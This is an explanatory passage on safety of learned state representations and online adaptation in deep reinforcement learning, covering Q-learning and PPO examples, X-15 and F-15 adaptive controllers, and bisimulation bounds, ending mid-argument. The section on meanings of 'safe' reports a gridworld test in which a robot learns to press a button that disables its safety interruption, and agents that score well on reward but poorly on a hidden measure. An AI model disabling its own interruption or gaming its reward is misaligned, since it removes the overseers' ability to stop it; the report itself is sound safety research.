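# Safety of learned state representations and online adaptation in deep reinforcement learning

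## How a deep reinforcement learning agent forms its state and changes its policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network that turns raw input, such as camera images, into actions or estimates of how good each action is. These agents have learned to play Atari games from the screen image and to make simulated humanoids run. Engineers also train them to control walking robots and robot arms, where contact with the ground or an object makes it slow to compute a new plan at every moment.

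Deep reinforcement learning agents raise two safety problems that engineered controllers mostly avoid. An engineer chooses the variables that a controller uses. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a docking controller that takes the robot's distance from the dock and its speed, and outputs an acceleration. Each variable has a known meaning and the control law usually does not change, so a proof or test of the controller stays valid. A deep reinforcement learning agent learns for itself which features of its situation matter, and it may keep changing its behaviour after it enters service. A test can therefore miss something that the features leave out, or describe behaviour that the agent no longer has.

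### The decision problem

A warehouse robot might carry bins to a loading dock and see through one camera. The usual mathematical model of its task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A state might consist of the robot's position and speed and the locations of forklifts and people. The actions might be to drive forward, turn left, turn right or stop, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. The state must contain everything from the past that helps to predict the next state and reward, a condition called the Markov property.

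The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Control engineers would say "feedback law", and would minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward.) Training aims at a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

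G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a numerical example. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the shorter route has a slightly higher value. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, and every direction from the far end of an aisle would have a value of zero.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The difference between them is the advantage, A = Q − V. If the robot's expected return at a junction is 0.52, and its expected return after turning left is 0.72, the advantage of turning left is 0.20. All of these values depend on the policy. If the robot changes how it drives after the junction, the value of turning left changes too,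 so value estimates must be updated as the policy changes.

### From camera image to action

An MDP assumes that the robot has the state, but the robot receives only an observation, in this case an image. One frame shows where a forklift is but not how fast it is moving, and one stretch of shelving looks much like the next. Murphy gives the example of a picture of a door, which could belong to many places in a building, each calling for a different action. One common remedy is to feed the network the last few frames together. Another is to use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step. Neither fully solves the problem. Lee warns that a short history supplies context without guaranteeing the Markov property, and Murphy notes that recurrent policies typically do not plan to gather the information they lack.

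The encoder is the part of the network that compresses the observation into a list of numbers called the latent state. The state representation is the mapping from what the robot observes to the internal features on which its policy and value estimates depend. The remaining layers compute the policy or the values from the latent state alone, so they cannot recover information the encoder drops. If a crouching worker and a stack of crates produce the same latent state, no training of the later layers can make the robot brake for one and not for the other.

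Echchahed and Castro (2025) observe in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that people in robotics and autonomous driving often still pick the features by hand. A designer might give the warehouse robot its heading error, its distance to the nearest obstacle and the width of the aisle. An inspector can check each of these features by measuring it, but they cover only what the designer thought of.

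The simplest way to learn features is end to end. The error in the robot's value estimates or policy flows back through the whole network and adjusts the encoder along with everything else, so reward alone shapes the features. If nobody stepped into an aisle during training, the reward signal would not train the encoder to tell a person from a pillar. Echchahed and Castro also report that end-to-end agents use data less efficiently and generalise worse as environments grow more complex, even when the change in the environment is minor.

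Many researchers therefore add a second training signal, such as reconstruction. A decoder network learns to reproduce the camera image from the latent state, and the encoder learns to keep the information the decoder needs. But the encoder can lose important details that fill only a small part of the image. If the texture of a concrete floor covers thousands of pixels and a warning lamp covers ten, the decoder can reconstruct the image well from a latent state that omits the lamp.

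An encoder can also be trained with prediction losses. A forward model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, which trains the encoder to keep information that determines how the scene changes. Used alone, this loss can be minimised by an encoder that maps every image to the same latent state, because the next state is then perfectly predictable. Echchahed and Castro describe this collapse, which is usually prevented by also predicting an observed quantity, such as the reward. An inverse model predicts which action led from one latent state to the next, so the encoder tends to represent what the robot can control. The robot does not control a forklift with its own driver, so an encoder trained only with an inverse model may not represent the forklift.

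*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for training signals based on dynamics and rewards because value targets shift throughout training. The argument is sensible, but Echchahed and Castro point out that no theory guarantees that an added prediction task will help the main one. Another family of methods comes closer to a guarantee by setting the distance between two latent states according to how much their rewards and likely successors differ. In the exact version, this distance is an upper bound on the difference between the states' optimal values. Practical versions approximate the distance, which can weaken the bound, and policy changes keep disturbing the distance during training.

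### One Q-learning update

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides methods that do not use a model of the environment into two groups. Value-based methods learn a value function and derive the policy from it. Policy optimisation methods represent the policy directly and adjust its parameters.

Q-learning is the classic value-based method. The robot keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then takes a random one in order to explore. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

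Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three squares that ends at a goal, which can stand for a short aisle leading to the dock. All estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode, the robot moves from the third square into the dock and receives a reward of 1, so the estimate for "forward" in the third square becomes 1. In the second episode, it moves from the second square to the third. It receives no reward, but the best action in the third square now has an estimate of 1, so the estimate for "forward" in the second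 square rises to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode, the estimate for "forward" in the first square rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The target uses the best next action, regardless of what the robot did next. Q-learning can therefore learn from experience gathered under a different behaviour policy, such as data from an older version of the robot or logs from a conventional control system. When it stores its estimates in a table, it provably converges to the optimal values if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule.

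No table has room for every possible camera image. The deep Q-network (DQN), which became famous in 2015 for learning Atari games, replaces the table with a neural network and takes gradient steps that shrink the squared gap between its estimate and the target. Every image shares the same weights, so a step taken for one situation also changes the estimates for very different ones. The target also changes, because the same network produces it. DQN makes training more stable with a replay buffer, which stores past transitions so that the network can train on random samples of them. It also uses a target network, a frozen copy of the weights that supplies the targets and that the algorithm updates only occasionally.

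These are heuristics, and the convergence proof for tables no longer holds when an approximator replaces the table. Murphy gives a known counterexample with seven states in which every reward is zero. The correct value is therefore zero everywhere, which even a linear approximator can represent exactly. Yet a close relative of the Q-learning update drives the weights to infinity when the data come from a different behaviour policy.

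### One PPO update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy optimisation method. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simpler substitute for methods that enforce a trust region, a limit on how far an updated policy may move from the previous one. The network outputs action probabilities directly. The robot drives for a fixed number of steps under its current policy and estimates the advantage of each action it took. The algorithm then goes over this batch several times, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, before the robot collects a new batch.

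The simplest advantage estimate uses only one step. Suppose the robot at the junction has a value estimate of 0.52, turns left, receives no reward and arrives somewhere with a value estimate of 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the estimated advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.20.

Training on one batch many times is risky because the batch was collected under the old policy and becomes less representative of the new one as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this without a limit often leads to destructively large updates. They limit the updates using the probability ratio ρ, which is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. For each action, PPO computes ρ × A and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, then maximises the average of the smaller value. The example below assumes that the old policy turned left with probability 0.40 and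 that ε is 0.2.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio ρ | Unclipped | Clipped | Smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| +0.20 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| −0.20 | 0.60 | 1.5 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.30 |

When turning left is a good move, raising its probability from 0.48 to 0.60 gains nothing, because the term has already reached its ceiling of (1 + ε) × A, as described in OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization*. When turning left is a bad move, cutting its probability below 0.32 gains nothing either. In the last row, the update has made a bad action more likely. Because PPO takes the smaller number, the full penalty applies and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

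Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The best alternative, an adjustable penalty on the distance between the old and new policies, averaged 0.74.

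Clipping removes an incentive to move the policy further but does not strictly bound the ratio. One network produces the ratios for all states, so updates on different actions interact (Liu, 2026). Liu expects this interaction to favour small changes, though it does not guarantee them. Many PPO agents couple updates even more tightly by sharing an encoder between the policy and value function, so errors in the value estimate also change the features that the policy uses. Lee states that PPO by itself does not guarantee that every action or trajectory is safe.

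### What can change once the robot is in use

The simplest approach is to train the robot, usually in simulation, and then freeze the network's weights. The network then maps the same input to the same action probabilities. Training across varied masses, frictions and sensor delays makes the frozen policy more robust to such variation, but it may still fail in a warehouse that differs substantially from anything in training.

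Alternatively, the robot keeps learning during deployment. It uses Q-learning, PPO or another algorithm to update its weights from new experience, so within days they differ from the weights that were tested.

In an intermediate case, the weights stay fixed, but the network also receives a record of recent experience, and its behaviour changes as the record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the field by this ability to solve new tasks without updating parameters, and reports the hypothesis that the network's forward pass carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) writes the policy as π(a | o, C), where o is the observation and C the context. In-context learning changes only C, not the weights of π that online learning updates.

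The history a policy receives can have a large effect on its behavior. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that improves over successive attempts at tasks such as placing a cup. The experimenters used the same weights in every condition but changed the history the policy received. Success stayed near zero when they blanked out the history. When they gave the policy the history of the first attempt every time, it improved once and then stopped.

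Confirming that a robot's frozen weights match the tested version therefore does not confirm that it will behave as it did in the test, unless its memory matches too. How to undo an adaptation also depends on where it is stored. In *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the current context, a retained external record (such as a saved correction) and the network's parameters, and note that these differ in how long a change persists and what a reset erases. Clearing the context may restore the tested robot, whereas undoing a weight update requires a saved copy of the old weights. For safety purposes, online adaptation includes both changes to memory and changes to weights.

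### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers attach the word "safe" to guarantees that differ a good deal in strength.

The strictest safety requirement is that the robot never enters a forbidden state, such as contact with a person. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists this among the field's standard problems and defines it as holding with probability one, during and after training.

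A looser and very common version limits expected cost. A cost function assigns a number to each undesirable event, and the policy must keep the expected discounted sum of these costs below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this form to its sharing the structure of the value function for reward. If a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 per shift, then without discounting, a robot that hits somebody once every ten shifts complies. With a cost discount of 0.99, it may hit people more often and still comply, because a collision at step 100 counts for only 0.37. Some versions limit the probability of a high total cost instead of its average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes all such cumulative limits from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step.

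The last meaning, safe policy improvement, is a guarantee that an update does not leave the new policy's expected return substantially below the old one's. Its ideal form is the policy improvement theorem, which Murphy proves. Under this theorem, if the new policy always takes the action that is best according to the old policy's exact values, its value is at least as high as the old policy's in every state. The theorem covers only what the reward measures, and a camera robot can only approximate it because it never has exact values.

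An update can raise an agent's expected return while making it less safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test environment in which a warehouse robot must pass through a narrow corridor. Half the time, an interruption stops the robot there so that it will not collide with workers. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. Pressing it takes a few extra steps but raises the expected return, so an update that teaches the robot to press the button satisfies any rule that return must not fall. The designers also scored agents on a hidden measure of the behavior they wanted. In problems of this type, the two deep reinforcement learning agents they tried did well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden measure.

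Meeting one of the other guarantees does not ensure meeting the rest, either. A parked robot touches nobody and incurs no cost, but its return is zero. Never entering a forbidden state implies a low expected cost only if the cost function penalizes those states and nothing else. The reverse inference requires more assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) derives special conditions on the cost function under which a limit on cumulative cost keeps a system inside its safe states. An ordinary collision count with a tolerance of 0.1 does not meet these conditions.

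## What engineered and adaptive controllers can guarantee

Engineers can prove that a fixed controller is stable, but only for a stated model of the machine and its sensors. They encountered several hazards of online adaptation in self-adjusting controllers decades before the first deep reinforcement learning agents.

### A stability proof in one variable

A simplified docking controller might use only the robot's distance e from its stopping point, in metres. At each step it commands a move of k × e back towards that point. The number k is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. The wheels deliver b times the commanded move, and b is 1 for a healthy robot on a dry floor. The error after one step is then

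e′ = e − bke = (1 − bk)e

With k = 0.5 and b = 1, a robot that starts 2 m away has errors of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. An engineer can prove that the error shrinks like this from every starting distance by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else and falls at every step. Here V = e² works, with values of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. In general, the next value is V′ = (1 − bk)²V, which is smaller than V whenever bk lies between 0 and 2.

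With k = 0.5, the proof holds for any robot with b between 0 and 4, so one with worn tyres that delivers only 60% of each commanded move still docks, but more slowly. The proof also gives safety in the strict sense of never entering a forbidden state. Because V never rises, a robot that starts 2 m from its stopping point never gets further than 2 m from it on either side.

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about the machine (which control engineers call the plant) and the sensor. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails.

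| Assumption | Violation | Error at successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| b stays in the proven range | b = 5, k = 0.5 | 2, −3, 4.5, −6.75 |
| The sensor is accurate | It reads 0.3 m too long | 2, 0.85, 0.28, −0.01, settling at −0.3 |
| The reading is current | bk = 1.5, reading one step old | 2, −1, −4, −2.5, 3.5, 7.25 |
| The actuator is strong enough | Error grows 20% a step by itself; each correction removes at most 1 | 6, 6.2, 6.44 |

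The delayed robot would have been stable with an up-to-date reading, with successive errors of 2, −1 and 0.5. The robot with the weak actuator recovers from an error of 4 but not from 6, so its guarantee covers only part of the state space.

The proof also does not cover anything that e does not measure. A worker standing between the robot and the dock does not affect e, so V keeps falling as the robot drives into the worker.

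### How the MH-96 set its gain

For an aircraft, b corresponds to control effectiveness, or how much turning acceleration each degree of surface deflection produces. It varied widely on the X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero at high altitude to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain high enough to steady the aircraft in thin air could make it unstable in dense air.

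An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation. Two of the three X-15s had conventional fixed-gain systems. The third, X-15-3, had the MH-96, a "self-adaptive" controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell.

The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the rate that a simple model of a well-behaved aircraft would produce, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. A separate circuit, the gain changer, filtered the control signal for the frequency at which instability first appears. It raised the gain when the oscillation at that frequency was weaker than a set threshold and lowered the gain when the oscillation was stronger. This kept the gain close to its critical value, where the system becomes unstable, without measuring control effectiveness.

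This worked well for most of the programme. Over 65 flights, NASA recorded only two persistent failures that affected the system's performance. The engineers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to design it, and it coped with changes to the airframe, including a coating that made one stabiliser an inch thicker than the other. In an appendix to the NASA report, an X-15 pilot called the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

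But the gain changer relied on a single signal, the amplitude of one oscillation, which could make it set the gain too low or too high. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some oscillation at the filtered frequency, so they lowered the gain even when the aircraft was stable. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose past its critical value. The oscillation then grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, after which it sustained itself at a constant size, a condition called a limit cycle.

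The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could take away control of the other. NASA describes two flights in which the pitch axis used up all the available control and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Thompson and Welsh report that the electrical noise repeatedly drove the MH-96's gains below the critical level and slowed their return.

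Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre exceeded its specified bank angles, and the nose started to drift to the right. Near the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. The procedure required him to switch off the MH-96, but Barshi and colleagues think he forgot. The main attitude instrument also had two display modes, and his control inputs suggest he was reading it in the wrong one.

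*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. Adams radioed at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. After three revolutions, at 10:34:30, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and swung the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

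### Two readings of the adaptive system's role

Barshi and colleagues blame the adaptive system for the final break-up, which they attribute to structural loads from the limit cycle. They think Adams could probably have prevented these loads by switching the MH-96 off. They do not blame the system for the whole accident. They say that arcing in untested equipment started the chain of events, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Orr and colleagues also stress the combination of electrical, control and instrument failures, and their effect on the pilot's decisions.

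The other reading is that the MH-96 was the wrong kind of adaptive controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading and went into a spin, and the controller's gains showed limit-cycle behaviour. The researchers concluded that the fault had moved the aircraft so far from the model used to design the controller that changing the gains could not compensate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre.

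The simulation by Dydek and colleagues shows that a controller designed for lost control effectiveness can handle a large loss that the MH-96 could not. It does not support their broader conclusion that modern controllers would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely. They assumed the 80% loss, whereas the flight data that Thompson and Welsh published in 1970 show electrical noise disturbing the gain changer. They also replaced the pilot with an automatic control loop, so the simulation could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin or his trouble with the display.

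The two readings are compatible. The limit cycle probably destroyed an aircraft that had just come out of its spin, and a better adaptive law might have prevented the limit cycle. Neither reading shows that adaptation started the accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to that date that killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Calculating an accident rate would also require a count of all flights by such vehicles.

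### Proving stability while the gain changes

The MH-96 had no stability proof. The redesigned controller adjusts its parameters using a law derived from a Lyapunov function. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same three researchers, develops this approach further. A one-variable example shows how a Lyapunov stability proof can work without exact knowledge of the plant.

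Suppose an error x grows by itself at a rate a that the designer does not know. The controller pushes back with gain θ, and θ rises at a rate of x²:

dx/dt = ax − θx,  dθ/dt = x²

The Lyapunov function includes both the error and the distance of the gain from a value that would be sufficient:

V = x² + (θ − a − 1)²

The rate of change of V is 2(a − θ)x² + 2(θ − a − 1)x² = −2x². The unknown a cancels out, so V falls whenever there is an error.

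If a = 1, x starts at 1 and θ starts at 0, then V starts at 5, so the error can never exceed √5, or about 2.24. The error rises from 1 to 1.41 while the gain is too low, then shrinks towards zero as the gain settles at 2.41. The proof allows this initial growth. If the aircraft would break apart at an error of 1.3, the controller would destroy it despite being stable.

Sensor noise keeps raising the gain θ even after the true error has gone, because x² is never negative and so θ can only rise. Noise with a typical size of 0.1 raises it by about 0.01 per second, or 10 in 1,000 seconds. A high gain does no harm in this idealised model, but in a real machine with delays it eventually causes oscillation. A common remedy is a dead zone, a threshold below which the controller ignores errors when it updates its parameters.

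In their proof for the redesigned X-15 controller, Dydek and colleagues linearise the aircraft's motion around a set of flight conditions and treat lost effectiveness as an unknown matrix. They also assume known actuator limits, so that the controller can subtract the error due to saturation before it adapts. This removes one weakness of the MH-96, but only if the model and the assumed limits match the aircraft.

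### A neural network that learned in flight

In the 2000s, NASA tested the F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System, which used neural networks that learned during flight, on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller calculated surface commands from a simplified model of the aircraft, and three small networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how engineers chose the networks' inputs, which included sensor readings and control commands. The networks multiplied some of these inputs together and took a weighted sum. Learning changed the weights, but not the choice of inputs or how they were combined.

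To test the system, the engineers simulated failures in flight. In one, they froze the left stabilator, a movable tail surface that helps control pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the intended pitching force and a strong roll. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report how two pilots rated the aircraft's handling while they held a precise position in formation. Lower ratings are better, and anything below 4 falls in the best band.

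| Frozen surface, relative to its normal position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response. In one case that the engineers analysed in detail, it also cut the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30%. But pilot B twice encountered a roll oscillation in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. The pilots were also learning, so the differences in the table may not be due to adaptation alone. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 with the same failure and no adaptation.

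Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to individual weights. One weight fed roll motion into the pitch command. It reduced unwanted pitching, as intended, but also distorted the response to roll commands. In their model of the aircraft, changing a second weight from −0.15 to −0.50 restored a normal roll response with no apparent drawback.

The network's dead zone had prevented it from making this change. The engineers had set the dead zone's thresholds at 120% of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. Formation flying mostly exercises pitch, and the roll errors stayed below the threshold even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond but also made it more sensitive to minor errors.

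NASA's engineers did not rely on a proof to keep the aircraft safe. Larson and colleagues write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounded errors and weights, but *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) describes the project's attempt to prove stability by Lyapunov methods as "not conclusive". The most likely explanation is that the proof covers the idealised learning law but not the complete aircraft. The network ran on a single computer with no backup, so the team assumed the network could issue an extreme command at any moment.

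The first safeguard tried was a monitor that switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded set flight limits. In a simulated runaway pitch command, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed under its limit.

The team then built a "floating limiter", which checked the network's commands before the aircraft responded to them. It placed a moving window around each command, within which the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed. If the command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge of the window, where the limiter slowed it and stopped the network's learning. If this lasted more than a fraction of a second (0.1 seconds for pitch), the system returned to the conventional controller. In the same simulated pitch failure, the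 peak fell to about 2.3 g.

The limiter disengaged the network 14 times during the project. Larson and colleagues acknowledge that in a few simulated cases it was "too efficient" and switched the network off almost at once. They also tuned the limiter's settings separately for each type and size of failure they planned to simulate. They would have had no settings prepared for an unexpected failure, although unexpected failures are the main reason to use an adaptive controller.

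### Which hazards need learned features

Several hazards can arise from adaptation alone. The MH-96 had no learned features, but it updated its gain from a corrupted signal and became unstable. The F-15's networks settled on different weights for pilots A and B with the same failure, so a test with one pilot did not show how the aircraft would behave with the other. An adaptive controller's behaviour also affects the data it adapts to. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that pilots had unconsciously begun to push the stick diagonally to compensate for the frozen surface. This linked pitch and roll in the data, which may have influenced the weights.

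Hand-chosen features can also fail to distinguish situations that need different responses. The MH-96's gain changer received one number, which could rise because the gain was too high or because a motor was arcing. Engineers knew what that number measured, so they could list what might corrupt it, but nobody has such a list for the latent state of a deep network.

Learned features also make proofs harder to interpret. The docking proof bounds a distance in metres. An engineer might find a Lyapunov function for a latent state, but it would bound the robot's distance from a person only if the encoder preserved that distance. Learned features make faults harder to diagnose as well. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could identify the weight that caused the roll problem because each weight multiplied a known input.

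Another hazard arises if an agent keeps training its encoder in service, because an update can change what the numbers in the latent state represent. A proof or limiter that engineers wrote for the old meaning may then no longer apply. The F-15 did not have this problem because a weight update could change how strongly a command depended on roll rate but not what roll rate meant.

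## When a representation merges situations that need different actions

An encoder has to merge situations to be useful. Thousands of images of the same aisle under slightly different lighting should produce much the same latent state, so that what the robot learns from one image carries over to the others. Aliasing occurs when an encoder gives the same or nearly the same latent state to situations that need different actions. Theorists have worked out which differences an encoder can discard without losing reward, but these results help keep people safe only if the reward accounts for their safety.

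### What an encoder has to preserve

A representation is Markov if the latent state and the action are enough to predict the expected reward and the probability of each next latent state. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of representation self-predictive and shows that many methods with different names aim to learn it. Some methods use errors in these predictions to limit how far an update moves the policy.

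Bisimulation expresses the same requirement as a relation between states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a procedure that finds the groups. It starts with all states in one group and keeps splitting any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching other groups.

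Exact bisimulation is too strict for most practical uses. Suppose the robot reaches the dock with probability 0.90 from one junction and 0.89 from another, and otherwise gets stuck. The junctions are not bisimilar, although treating them as the same would do almost no harm. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives it in this form:

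d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γW ]

W is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of x and y. It measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If the robot earns 1 at the dock and nothing when stuck, those two outcomes are 1 apart. 0.01 of the probability has to move between them, so with γ = 0.9 the junctions are 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 apart. Their optimal values, 0.810 and 0.801, differ by the same amount.

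Weaker conditions on a representation allow it to merge more situations. Walsh, Li and Littman list five conditions in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* and report which keep planning and Q-learning reliable. Ni and colleagues also analyse a stronger condition, under which the latent state predicts the next observation itself. In the table, each condition implies the ones below it.

| What the encoder preserves | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
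|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next observations | Optimal | Optimal |
| Rewards and next latent states (Markov, bisimulation) | Optimal | Optimal |
| Q-values of every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal Q-values | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not settle, but ranks the best action first |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

As an example of the last row, suppose "forward" is the best action in two squares but returns 1 from one and 0.2 from the other. If the encoder merges the squares, both get the same value estimate, so a robot at the junction before them cannot use the estimates to choose the better square. Walsh and colleagues give a grid world in which the horizontal position alone determines the best action, but planning with only that coordinate produces a suboptimal policy.

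A representation trained only on value estimates is guaranteed, at best, to preserve the optimal Q-values. Ni and colleagues prove that also training it to predict the next latent state is enough to make it Markov. The expected reward can then be computed from the Q-values and the next-state prediction, because it equals Q(z, a) minus the discounted value of the best next action. These results assume exact values and predictions, which a neural network only approximates.

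### How much reward a merger can cost

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the loss from approximate merging. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an encoder merges states only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. The Q-values of the merged problem are then within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. An action that looks best can therefore be worse than the true best action by at most twice that amount. The robot may make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most

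2ε / (1 − γ)²

| γ | ε | Largest possible loss under the bound | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 200 | 100 |

The bound gives no useful guarantee once it reaches the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, this happens at ε = 0.005, so only very similar states can be merged with any guarantee. Abel and colleagues' bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities is much looser, because small errors in many transition probabilities can add up. For 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of about 18,000 when the largest possible value is 10.

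Both bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with no discounting by defining the distance between two states as the value of a game. One player picks an action in either state to expose a difference in reward, and the second player picks the closest match in the other state. This distance bounds the difference in optimal total reward between the two states when those totals are finite, but it can be infinite.

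All these guarantees concern reward. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for docking and can run over a worker's foot without slowing down. An aisle with a foot in it and an empty aisle then have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching the dock. The two aisles are bisimilar, so an encoder can merge them with ε = 0 and a guaranteed loss of zero. If it does, the robot will drive over the foot. Among the conditions in the first table, only predicting the next observation would force the encoder to keep the two aisles apart.

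### Does training for reward remove hazards?

Arguably, training may leave hazards out of the features even when the reward penalizes collisions. Hazards are rare, so they contribute little to the training loss, which puts little pressure on the encoder to represent them. If the encoder merges a hazardous situation with a safe one, the policy must respond to both in the same way.

A calculation supports the claim about rarity. Suppose a person appears in one image in 10,000, and ignoring the person makes the value estimate wrong by 1. This adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error. An ordinary error of 0.1 on every image adds 0.01, so reducing that 0.01 by 1% lowers the loss as much as representing the person does.

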